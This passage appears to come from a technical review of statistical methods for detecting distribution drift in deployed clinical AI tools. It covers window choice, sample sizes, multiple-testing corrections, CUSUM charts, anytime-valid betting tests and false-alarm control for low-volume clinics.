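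In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that perceived drift is a product of how the data is divided into windows, and not necessarily of the process that generated it. In their example, the mean of a measurement climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the record in half, it compares averages about 5 apart, and neither half resembles the distribution at the start or the end. This shows that the size and date of a detected change depend on the windows, but not that the change is an illusion. If the cases are independent and the threshold is calibrated, two windows that differ by far more than chance allows came from a process that changed, wherever the boundary lay.

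How long a change lasts limits how reliably it can be detected, because the number of cases available is the arrival rate multiplied by the change's duration. At ten cases a day, a three-week fault spans only 210 cases, which is too few to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 8% with any window length.

### Running two windows at once

No single window length suits both sudden and slow changes, so a team can run a short window and a long one side by side. Kifer and colleagues ran four. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) uses two, with lengths of 5 and 20 in its illustration. That method needs labels because it tracks the share of correct predictions, but short and long windows can also be paired when measuring divergences. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* found that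 shorter windows did better on abrupt changes and longer ones on gradual changes, but its results varied little with length and it used a single window of 60.

Using a short and a long window together covers a range of changes that neither covers alone, and adds about a tenth to the delay. Running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and the simplest remedy is to run each at 2.5% instead of 5%. With windows of 200 and 2,000 cases, the short one then needs 105 new cases instead of 95 to respond to a rise to 15%, and the long one needs 1,040 instead of 940 to respond to a rise to 8%. A hospital with 200 cases a day could fill both windows in ten days, but at ten cases a day the long window takes nearly seven months to fill, and its first comparison may span a change of season.

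### What real medical images show about sample size

Using the formulas requires knowing how far the outputs will move. Two studies measured detection on medical images, where it is harder to predict how a change in patients will affect a model's outputs.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared three label-free drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The first detector used a numerical summary of each image from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), the second used the outputs of a classifier that predicted 14 findings per image, and the third used both. Each detector measured the difference between two sets of images with the maximum mean discrepancy and obtained a p-value by shuffling.

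To study natural drift from the arrival of COVID-19, the researchers drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward through time. The combined detector registered the start and end of the first wave, each with a delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. Some delay is likely because pre-pandemic X-rays in a 30-day period dilute the sample until enough pandemic X-rays accumulate.

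Kore and colleagues also simulated drift by replacing part of the recent sample with patients from one group. The result is a mixture, like a window that contains data from both before and after a change. A "40% increase" in men means that 40% of the recent images are all from men and the rest follow the usual mix, so if half the patients are normally men, their share rises to 70%. With 500 images in each set, the combined detector's p-value never fell below 0.1, however large the increase. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 at the 40% increase. The hospital system produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a clinic producing ten a day would need over a year to collect that many. Kore and colleagues conclude that small institutions may have to either check less often or accept lower sensitivity.

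With 4,000 images, sensitivity varied by group in ways the researchers could not fully explain. The combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those aged 65 and over. Group size partly explains this gap. The younger group's share of patients rises from 6% to 10.7%, and the older group's from 62% to 73.4%. The chi-squared distances are 0.039 and 0.055, so the two changes are much closer in size than 5% and 30% are. Rarity can't be the full explanation, because inpatients, the largest group by type of visit, were easier to detect than the less common outpatients. How different a group's images look must also matter. The detector that used only the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, which is encouraging for output monitoring.

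Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated the checks a manufacturer might run after selling a device. They used 130,486 retinal images from Californian clinics and a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Their best detector was a second neural network that learned to tell recent images from older ones. All tests ran at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of simulated shifts this detector found after training on 1,000 recent and 1,000 older images.

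| Recent images | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | 39% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Only women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

A clinic would probably need more images than these low numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, the detector had to learn from 1,000 images from the changed period in addition to the 100 recent ones, so a clinic with ten patients a day would wait nearly four months for a result. Second, the shifts were complete. For instance, every recent patient had another eye disease, when normally about one in ten does. If only a tenth of the recent images came from the new group, the change would be a tenth as large and detection would take roughly a hundred times as many images.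 This partly explains why this study needed only hundreds of images while the Canadian one needed thousands.

Koch and colleagues also tested a simpler detector that applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the grading model's outputs, class by class, and needs no training images from the changed period. It detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases every time with as few as 100 images, and the shift to unreadable images with about 50. It missed a shift to women only, which the classifier-based detector found 79% of the time when trained on 30,000 images. This miss is tolerable for output monitoring because the grading model detected 66% of serious cases in both women and men. Missing a shift to Latin American patients only, who already made up 69% of the data, is also less worrying because the model's sensitivity for them matched its overall sensitivity.

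### When every change is significant

Other monitors have very many cases. *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) examined a year of outputs from a commercial mammography tool. The tool had sorted 303,222 studies from 66 clinical settings in the United States into "suspicious" and "not suspicious" at three possible thresholds. The JS distances between the first six months and the last six were 0.0153, 0.00935 and 0.00808. The researchers described these as very close to zero and concluded that they had observed no significant drift.

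All three distances are statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers give the distance a range of 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. With about 151,600 studies in each half, chance alone would push the distance above 0.003 only 5% of the time. The smallest reported distance is 2.7 times that limit and the largest is five times. Because the test statistic grows with the square of the distance, chance would produce even the smallest less than once in a million comparisons. If the split were uneven and one half held just 50,000 studies, all three would still be well past the limit. The monthly figures are consistent with this, since at the first threshold the share of suspicious studies varied more from month to month than sampling noise alone would explain.

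Onieva and colleagues may still be right that the tool was stable in practice. If it marked about 5% of studies as suspicious, a distance of 0.0153 corresponds to a change of about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 4.6% to 5.4%. Many clinics would accept that, but others might object to having one-sixth more women flagged. Calling the tool stable was a judgement about which changes matter, and they gave no limit for an acceptable change.

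A monitor therefore needs an effect-size limit as well as a significance threshold. Ba makes the same argument and recommends reporting the estimated divergence with a confidence interval whenever a test rejects. For the chatbot, that is a KL divergence of 0.018, with an interval from 0.011 to 0.025. Ba's general bands for divergence are a poor guide for clinical tools. They class anything below 0.01 as negligible, including the rise from 5% to 8%, which has a KL divergence of 0.008 but gives the radiologist 60% more scans to read.

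A fixed limit in percentage points avoids this problem. The department in the earlier example could raise an alert only if the flagged share has moved by at least two points and by more than the noise limit. With 480 cases, the noise limit is itself about two points, so the fixed limit changes almost nothing. With 25,000 cases, the noise limit falls to 0.3 points, and the fixed limit prevents alerts about trivial changes. The fixed limit must be below the smallest change worth detecting. If the department set it at three points, a true rise of exactly three points would cross it only about half the time, however many cases the window held.

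## How repeated and parallel checks multiply false alarms

If a hospital tests a tool's outputs every week at the 5% level, it will get a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, even if nothing ever changes and the test is perfectly calibrated. That makes 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the tool reports ten findings and the hospital tests each one, it can expect 26 a year. With independent findings, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. (The 14 features in Singh's experiment multiplied false alarms in the same way.)

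Findings on the same scan are rarely independent. For example, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart often occur together. This correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer weeks without changing their expected number.

Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster. Suppose a monitor recomputes a 30-day window every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. It will raise false alarms on about 18 days a year, in roughly four runs. After one false alarm, the chance of another the next day is about three in four, because the two windows share 29 days. A common precaution is to wait for a second alert before acting, and the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests a version of this for smoothed data. Requiring two alerts in a row cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% when the windows don't overlap, but only to 3.8% with the 30-day window.

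### Average run length and other ways to state the rate

The average run length is the expected number of checks or cases until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent checks, it is 1 divided by the test's significance level. The table shows it alongside the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks.

| Level of each weekly test | Average run length | Chance of any false alarm in a year |
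| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 weeks | 93% |
| 1% | 100 weeks | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 weeks | 5% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 5%, the hospital needs an average run length of 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, even if it may replace the tool in five. The average is also a poor predictor of how long any single run will last. When the average is 20 weeks, half of all first false alarms come within 14 weeks.

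Software for hospital quality control sometimes starts from the yearly chance of a false alarm instead. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that operates on one patient a day and wants that chance to be at most 5%. If false alarms are about equally likely on any day, this corresponds to an average run length of roughly 7,100 patients.

Whether run length is counted in cases or days also matters. A run length of 10,000 cases lasts 50 days at a hospital with 200 cases a day and nearly three years at a clinic with ten. If a vendor sets the same limit for both, the hospital will get about 20 times as many false alarms per year as the clinic.

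A stricter standard covers the monitor's whole lifetime. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor α-valid if the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. A monitor with a finite average run length can't meet this standard, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

### Correcting for several findings, sites and subgroups

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten findings, the hospital tests each at 0.5%, and the chance of any false alarm that week is at most 5%, whether or not the findings are correlated. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

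The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. Ba recommends it for monitoring many features within one period. The team sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/K) × 5%, and raises alerts for the k smallest. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.041. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure raises four alerts. Bonferroni would raise one, and uncorrected tests would raise five.

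When nothing has changed, every alert is false, so Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the chance of any alert that week to 5%. It becomes more lenient only when some findings have changed. This suits a team that reviews alerts before acting on them. Bonferroni is the better choice if a single alert would make the hospital switch the tool off. Ba states the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee for independent tests. Findings on the same scan aren't independent, but the guarantee also covers some kinds of positive correlation.

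Testing each site and subgroup separately multiplies the number of tests. Ten findings at five sites in four age groups make 200 tests a week, or ten false alarms a week without correction. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test from 5% to 0.025%. To detect a rise in the positive rate from 5% to 8% with 80% power, each test then needs about 1,170 cases instead of 480. Splitting the data delays detection even more. If the five sites together handle 200 cases a day, spread evenly across sites and age groups, each test receives ten a day and takes almost four months to collect enough cases. The hospitals would do better to choose a few subgroups in advance, such as those in which the tool performed worst during validation.

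Neither correction helps with an endless sequence of checks, because both limit errors only within one week, and each new week brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that applies Bonferroni to its ten findings every week still has up to a 93% chance of a false alarm within a year, the same as if it ran one uncorrected test a week. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes the same calculation for a language-model system that renews a statistical certificate after every 100 queries. With a 5% error chance per certificate, the probability that at least one fails approaches 100% as the renewals continue.

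If the hospital knows how many checks it will make, it can apply Bonferroni across time as well. If the number is unlimited, it can give each check a share of a fixed total. For example, the j-th check could use a level of 5%/(j(j + 1)), because these levels never add up to more than 5%, however long monitoring continues. The first check then uses 2.5%, but the 52nd uses 0.0018%. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, notes that under such schedules the threshold is so high by the time a late change occurs that detection can take very long.

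Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose no stream ever changes and a team acts on the first alerts it receives. All of those alerts are false, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%. Raising the average run length to 10,000 observations delays the alerts but leaves the rate at 100%. Controlling the rate at each fixed date doesn't help either, because the date on which the team acts depends on the data.

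One proposal is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring, a ratio called error over patience. A team that expects to monitor for at most 500 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the ratio to 0.1/500, or 0.0002 per day. This also guarantees an average run length of at least 5,000 days. Unlike a run length alone, the ratio limits false alerts about unchanged sites after other sites have changed. That makes it a sensible target for a hospital network, though few teams are likely to have software for it yet.

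### How CUSUM works

A weekly test discards last week's evidence, so a small rise that continues for months has to be significant in a single week before anyone hears of it. CUSUM, the cumulative sum chart that E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward. It works as follows:

1. Choose the baseline share rᵢ of each output category, and the changed share qᵢ that the chart should detect.
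2. Start a running total at zero.
3. When a case falls in category i, add ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) to the total.
4. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alert when the total reaches a limit h.

For a rise in the positive rate from 5% to 8%, each flagged case adds ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 to the total, and each unflagged case adds ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032. About 15 unflagged cases cancel one flagged case. At a true rate of 5%, the total falls by 0.0070 per case on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 8%, it rises by 0.0081 per case on average and eventually reaches the limit.

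These averages are KL divergences. The upward drift is KL(changed‖baseline), and the downward drift is −KL(baseline‖changed). CUSUM therefore adds up, case by case, the same log ratios that a windowed KL divergence averages, except that the changed shares are set in advance instead of measured from the window.

Resetting the total to zero keeps a long quiet period from pushing it far below zero, which would delay the next alert. The total depends only on the cases since the last reset, so *Change Detection Algorithms* describes the result as a sliding window of random size, and the team doesn't have to choose a window length.

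The chart must be designed to detect a particular change. The next table gives the average number of cases until an alert for a chart designed for 8%, with its limit set for an average run length of 10,000 cases.

| True positive rate | Average cases until an alert |
| --- | --- |
| 5% (no change) | 10,000 |
| 6% | 1,900 |
| 8% | 410 |
| 10% | 210 |
| 15% | 95 |

At a positive rate of 6%, the total still tends to fall, so only chance runs of flagged cases trigger alerts. This can be useful because the chart reacts slowly to changes that the hospital considers too small to matter. Detecting a fall in the positive rate requires a second chart, which produces its own false alarms.

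The baseline must also be accurate. If the baseline is set at 5% but the true rate has always been 5.5%, the average run length drops from 10,000 cases to about 3,900. An error of about half a percentage point is typical when the baseline is estimated from a reference window of 2,000 cases.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts such as CUSUM for clinical AI. It borrows a distinction from hospital quality control between common-cause variation, the normal fluctuation of a stable system, and special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system. The control limit should separate the two. For seasonal outcomes, the paper suggests modelling the expected value and charting the difference from it, which would also work for a flu model's winter outputs.

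In their simulated example, an algorithm forecasts blood pressure from a patient's current pressure and heart rate, and one new patient arrives at each time step. At step 30, the average current pressure shifts slightly and the relation between inputs and outcome shifts more. Three CUSUM charts track the two inputs and the forecast errors, and an alert comes at step 35. This five-patient delay is much shorter than those in the table above, but it comes from one simulated run. Each chart has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 14% if they are independent.

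### How KL divergence limits the speed of detection

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established the link between divergence and delay. Lorden measured delay pessimistically, as the average number of cases after the change given the least helpful possible history before it. Among all methods with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest achievable delay approaches

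ln γ / KL(changed‖baseline)

as γ becomes very large, and CUSUM achieves it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that later work proved a slightly modified CUSUM to be exactly optimal by this measure for every run length, not only very long ones.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model's text becomes unreliable, gives an intuitive explanation of the formula. Each case after the change adds KL(changed‖baseline) units of evidence on average, and meeting the false-alarm limit requires ln γ units in total. Halving the divergence therefore doubles the delay, while a tenfold increase in the run length adds only a fixed number of cases. Halving the size of the change itself makes detection take about four times as long, as with windowed tests.

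The formula is a poor guide to the actual number of cases in the example. With γ = 10,000 and a divergence of 0.0081, it gives 9.21/0.0081, or about 1,140 cases. Approximations that go back to the statistician Abraham Wald are more accurate here:

average run length ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / KL(baseline‖changed)

average delay ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / KL(changed‖baseline)

A run length of 10,000 requires a limit h of about 4.3, which gives an average delay of about 410 cases. That delay is two days at 200 cases a day, or six weeks at ten cases a day.

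CUSUM's delay appears to beat the theoretical lower bound because that bound holds only asymptotically, as the average run length grows. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives CUSUM's average run length as eʰ times an unspecified constant, where h is the alarm threshold. In this example the constant is about 143, because each case carries so little evidence that even a false climb to the threshold takes many cases. An average run length of 10,000 cases therefore requires a threshold of only about ln(10,000/143), or 4.25. A team that instead set the threshold at ln 10,000, or 9.21, would get an average run length of about 1.4 million cases and a delay of about 1,000.

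Wald's approximations ignore overshoot, the amount by which the total exceeds the limit on the last case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, gives a general upper bound on the average overshoot, and that bound is 2.2 here. The true average is far smaller, since no single case adds more than 0.47 to the total. A limit of 4.3 therefore gives a run length a little longer than planned, and a team can fine-tune the limit by simulation.

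Separate windows of 500 cases tested at the 5% level also have an average run length of 10,000 cases. If the rise to 8% begins at the start of a window, a one-sided test detects it after about 570 cases on average. Shorter windows tested at a stricter level come closer to CUSUM's 410 cases, so CUSUM is only modestly faster than a well-chosen window. Its practical advantage is avoiding the risk of a badly chosen window, which can take much longer to detect the rise.

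### Tests that stay valid however long they run

Anytime-valid tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, no matter how often the team checks. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose someone starts with one unit of money and bets that the positive rate is 8%, not 5%. Each flagged case multiplies the money by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each unflagged case multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. If the rate is still 5%, the bets are fair, because 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1. The monitor raises an alert when the money reaches 20 units. The chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 through fair bets is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality (1939). The running amount is an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop, if nothing has changed.

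The CUSUM scores are the logarithms of these multipliers, but CUSUM never lets their running total fall below zero, which is like giving a losing bettor a free new stake. This lets CUSUM respond quickly to late changes, but it also makes a false alarm certain eventually.

Without free stakes, the bettor loses almost all the money during a long stable period. After 10,000 unchanged cases, the monitor would typically need about 9,000 changed cases to reach 20 units. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) reduces this problem by dividing the stake among bets that start at different times. The bet that starts at case τ receives 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the money, and the shares add up to one unit.

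With the stake divided this way, the delay in detecting a rise to 8% after 10,000 unchanged cases is roughly 1,900 cases, compared with 410 for the CUSUM chart above. Part of the gap comes from the stronger guarantee against false alarms, since a CUSUM chart with only a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 cases has a delay of about 770. The rest comes from the guarantee having no end date.

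These bets require a known baseline. Without one, a conformal test martingale can bet on ranks. It ranks each new score against the earlier ones and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, each rank is equally likely and the p-values are uniform. Farran's monitor counts how many past p-values fell in each of 100 bins and bets more on the fuller bins. If the distribution shifts, new scores concentrate in certain ranks and the bets start to win.

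Farran tested this monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor tracks calibration, so it needs the true outcomes, which an output monitor does not, but the betting method is the same for both. The table shows the share of streams with a false alarm before the change, and the mean delay for an abrupt change and for one that began in part of the input space and then spread. The competitors ran at their default settings in River, a Python library.

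| Method | False alarm before the change | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, spreading change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farran's monitor | 3.8% | 77 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 115 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 656 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 70 |

KSWIN repeats a fixed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window. Running it thousands of times raised false alarms in all but a few streams, so its delay is measured only on those few. ADWIN was better than Farran's monitor on every measure in the table. Farran replies that ADWIN limits errors at each check and not over the whole stream, so its 0.9% false alarm rate would grow with a longer stable period. This is true, but the benefit of a whole-stream guarantee didn't appear within 2,500 cases, which is more than many clinics see in half a year.

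Ranking new scores against all earlier ones can also hide a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that scores from after a shift gradually enter the comparison pool, where they make later scores look normal. A slow monitor may therefore lose the signal before it gathers enough evidence. A more recent variant compares every score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the sampling error in that set.

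The penalty is necessary because reusing a fixed reference breaks the simple guarantee. If the reference happens to contain too few high scores, bets on high scores will keep winning even though nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a frozen reference without such a penalty, and states that its false-alarm rate is measured on test streams, not proved.

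The guarantee can fail completely when cases depend on one another. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a conformal test martingale to a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as weather, electricity use and road traffic. At a 5% level, at most about seven of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm. All 135 raised alerts, with between 18 and 1,340 per run. On artificial data with independent scores, the same code raised an alert in at most one of 60 runs.

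Some of the 135 runs may have contained real changes, since Han and Qu don't claim that the original data were stable. But real changes can't be the full explanation, because the complete system also raised alerts in all 60 runs when they fed it artificial data without drift. The system's scores therefore violate the assumption of exchangeability, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. Switching to e-detectors, which control the average run length instead, didn't help on the real streams. A frozen clinical model doesn't keep adjusting itself as this system does, but weekly routines and repeated scans can still make its scores dependent. Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on data without drift and publishing the raw number of alerts. A hospital can do this with stored outputs from a stable year.

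### The case for statistically valid monitoring in clinics

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring with stated error rates should be standard for clinical AI. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Existing checks tend to be manual and irregular, and clinicians may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients. Hospitals and regulators can reproduce and audit a test with a known false-alarm rate and known power.

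Dolin and colleagues propose a two-stage scheme. A hospital first tests whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance, and then looks for the patient groups most affected. The second stage needs labels, and so does the first-stage test for concept drift, so the scheme doesn't solve the problem of missing labels, which Dolin and colleagues list as open. The scheme sets no tolerance for changes in the data, so at a busy hospital the first stage will also flag trivial ones.

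A 5% level for a single comparison of data from before and after deployment does not limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% when the comparison is repeated a hundred times. Dolin and colleagues point to two methods for running many monitors at once. SAFFRON divides an allowed amount of error among a sequence of tests and restores some of it after each discovery, and e-BH is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses e-values, a betting-based measure of evidence, instead of p-values. A hospital that adopts their framework needs a method of this kind, or a stated average run length, before it can call its monitoring valid over time.

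A harder objection to conformal martingales is that patients at the same site, in the same period or under the same treatment are correlated, which is partly why Dolin and colleagues reject the method. But these correlations also violate their own two-sample tests' assumption that cases within each period are independent, which they list as a limitation.

Even weak dependence between cases can greatly increase false alarms. If cases come in sessions of 20 and any two cases in a session have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the positive rate is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times its value under independence. The nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm 16% of the time, and the average run length of weekly checks falls from 20 weeks to about six. A hospital can estimate this inflation from its stored outputs and widen its limits accordingly. The stated error rate is then only an estimate, but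 it is still more informative than an alert threshold with no stated rate.

The other practical limit is staff. Feng and colleagues expect an investigation to involve clinicians, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developer, and they propose a dedicated hospital unit to coordinate them. Small clinics are unlikely to have one. A team should therefore set its thresholds according to how many false alarms it can investigate. If it can handle four a year and runs 200 charts, each chart needs an average run length of 50 years. With ten charts, two and a half years is enough, and each chart can react to smaller changes.

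## How clinics with few cases can control false alerts

If a clinic runs a tool on 30 scans a month and the tool normally flags 5% of them, the clinic can expect one or two flagged scans a month. About a fifth of months will have none. The table gives the exact binomial probability of an alert at four possible limits, for an unchanged rate and for two higher ones.

| Alert when a month has | Rate still 5% (false alarm) | Rate now 8% | Rate now 15% |
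| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or more positives | 19% | 43% | 85% |
| 4 or more | 6.1% | 22% | 68% |
| 5 or more | 1.6% | 9% | 48% |
| 6 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |

With a limit of five, the clinic gets a false alarm about once in five years but takes 11 months on average to notice a rise to 8%. Lowering the limit to three shortens that delay to about ten weeks but causes more than two false alarms a year.

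With only 30 yes-or-no outputs, a clinic can't improve on a test that counts the positives. The count contains all the information the outputs provide about the positive rate, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects a rise more often. To reduce false alerts, the clinic therefore has to add more cases or another kind of information, or accept slower detection or less sensitivity to small changes.

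A fall in the rate of flagged cases is harder to detect than a rise. Even if the tool stopped flagging cases entirely, the clinic would have to wait three months before the chance of seeing no flags at the old rate dropped to 1%.

Large hospitals have the same problem with their specialised tools. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and monitors itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, but five run at most 16 times a week, including one that runs only three times.

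### Fewer bins, longer windows and minimum counts

Merging bins is the easiest way to reduce false alerts. With ten bins and 30 scans compared against a very large reference, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.30, so an unchanged tool would exceed the 0.25 cut-off used in banking in a typical month. With two bins, the average falls to 0.033, but the clinic can no longer see any movement within a bin. If the tool outputs scores, the clinic can detect some of this movement by also tracking the average score, because every scan contributes to it.

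JS divergence is still noisier at clinics with fewer cases, so a network that applied one JS threshold everywhere would get most of its false alarms from its smallest clinics. Ba calls JS divergence the natural choice for comparing values across datasets without rescaling, because it has a fixed upper limit, but that limit doesn't reduce the noise.

A window with a fixed number of cases keeps the false-alarm rate from changing with monthly volume. The limit of five positives gives a false-alarm rate of 5.7% in a month with 42 scans and 0.15% in a month with 18. If the clinic instead waits for 120 scans, about four months' work, and alerts at 11 positives, it gets a false alarm about every nine years. Detecting a rise to 8% still takes 11 months on average, but detecting a jump to 15% would take about four months instead of two.

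Many monitors don't test a window until it holds a minimum number of cases, because tiny samples can produce extreme values and make approximate formulas unreliable. The usual rule of five expected cases per category would require 100 scans here, because only 5% are positive. But the minimum has to suit the site. CheXstray, the chest X-ray monitor described earlier, skips any 30-day window with fewer than 150 examinations, so if a clinic with 30 scans a month copied its settings, it would never run a test.

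A dashboard should show "too few cases" when a window is below the minimum, because staff could otherwise assume that the monitor has tested the data and found nothing. The minimum also shouldn't block alerts about extreme results. If the tool flags four of the first five scans after a scanner service, a result that extreme would occur by chance only about once in 33,000 times, so the alert shouldn't wait for another 95 scans.

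### Exact limits and repeated breaches

For yes-or-no outputs, exact binomial probabilities are easy to compute and make a large difference with so few cases. With 30 scans, the chi-squared threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gives 23%. Most of these false alarms come from months without positives, as in the earlier example of a 20-case window.

Even with exact probabilities, the clinic can have a false-alarm rate of 1.6% or 6.1%, but nothing in between. The 1.6% is correct only if the clinic knows its normal rate exactly. If the clinic estimated the 5% from the previous year's 360 scans, 18 of them positive, a permutation test gives a probability of 2.4% for five or more positives in the new month.

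A clinic can also reduce false alarms by alerting only after repeated breaches. If p is the chance of a breach in any one month and the months are independent, the average wait for two breaches in a row is (1 + p)/p² months. If the clinic alerts only after two consecutive months with four or more positives, false alarms come about 24 years apart, and a rise to 8% takes 26 months to detect. A single-month limit of six gives a similar false-alarm rate but takes 34 months to detect the same rise. The two-month rule is therefore better for small, lasting changes, but it cannot detect a fault that lasts only a month.

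A leukaemia laboratory at the Mayo Clinic uses a much stricter rule of this kind (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*). The laboratory uses flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, to look for traces of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia after treatment. A neural network classifies the cells, and a technologist corrects the results.

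The drift monitor checks the network's inputs, not its outputs. For each patient sample, it takes 10,000 random cells, compresses and then reconstructs their measurements, and records the reconstruction error. A sample triggers an alert if its error is more than three standard deviations from the training average. The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction.

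In six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered alerts, but no day met the rule for drift. Seventeen of the 26 had a high burden of leukaemia, which was rare in the training data, and the other nine had different lymphomas or unusual cells. The alerts were therefore useful as warnings about individual patients for whom the network might be unreliable. A laboratory that treated each alert as evidence of drift would have investigated its equipment unnecessarily about once a week.

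But the rule is so strict that a lack of alarms is only weak evidence against moderate drift. The laboratory handles about seven samples per working day. If a bad batch of reagent pushed half of all samples over the limit, the rule would take four or five working days on average to raise an alarm. If the batch raised the share over the limit from the usual 3% to 20%, the average wait would be about ten months. A CUSUM chart of the same alerts, set for one false alarm per 10,000 samples, would detect that change after about 30 samples, or about four working days.

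### CUSUM at low volume, and the FAMOS study

CUSUM suits small clinics because it keeps weak evidence from earlier months. The table compares the monthly rules with the previous section's CUSUM chart, which is designed to detect a rise to 8% and has an average run length of 10,000 scans.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, rise to 8% | Average delay, rise to 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
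| 5 or more positives in a month | 5 years | 11 months | 2 months |
| 6 or more positives in a month | 25 years | 34 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 or more, two months running | 24 years | 26 months | 3.6 months |
| CUSUM | 28 years | 14 months | 3.2 months |

If the clinic accepts one false alarm every five years, as with the first rule, CUSUM's delay in detecting the rise to 8% falls to about eight months, which is the best result so far but still slow.

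The main cost of CUSUM is the accurate baseline it needs. This clinic would take over five years to collect 2,000 scans, and even then its estimate would typically be off by about half a percentage point. A change in patients also looks like a change in the tool. Risk adjustment reduces this second problem by giving each scan its own expected rate. If a patient with given characteristics has probability π of a positive output, and the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, then

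a positive output adds ln[2/(1 + π)] and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + π).

A positive adds 0.64 for a young patient with π = 5%, but only 0.51 for an older patient with π = 20%, because the older patient was more likely to test positive.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method at two NHS trusts. The researchers ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial products that each report a list of findings. For every finding, they fitted a logistic regression to the earliest cases to estimate the expected probability of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. They used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output (over-finding) and another to detect a halving (under-finding). They set each chart's limit by simulating 5,000 runs with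 no change and choosing a value that about 5% of the runs crossed.

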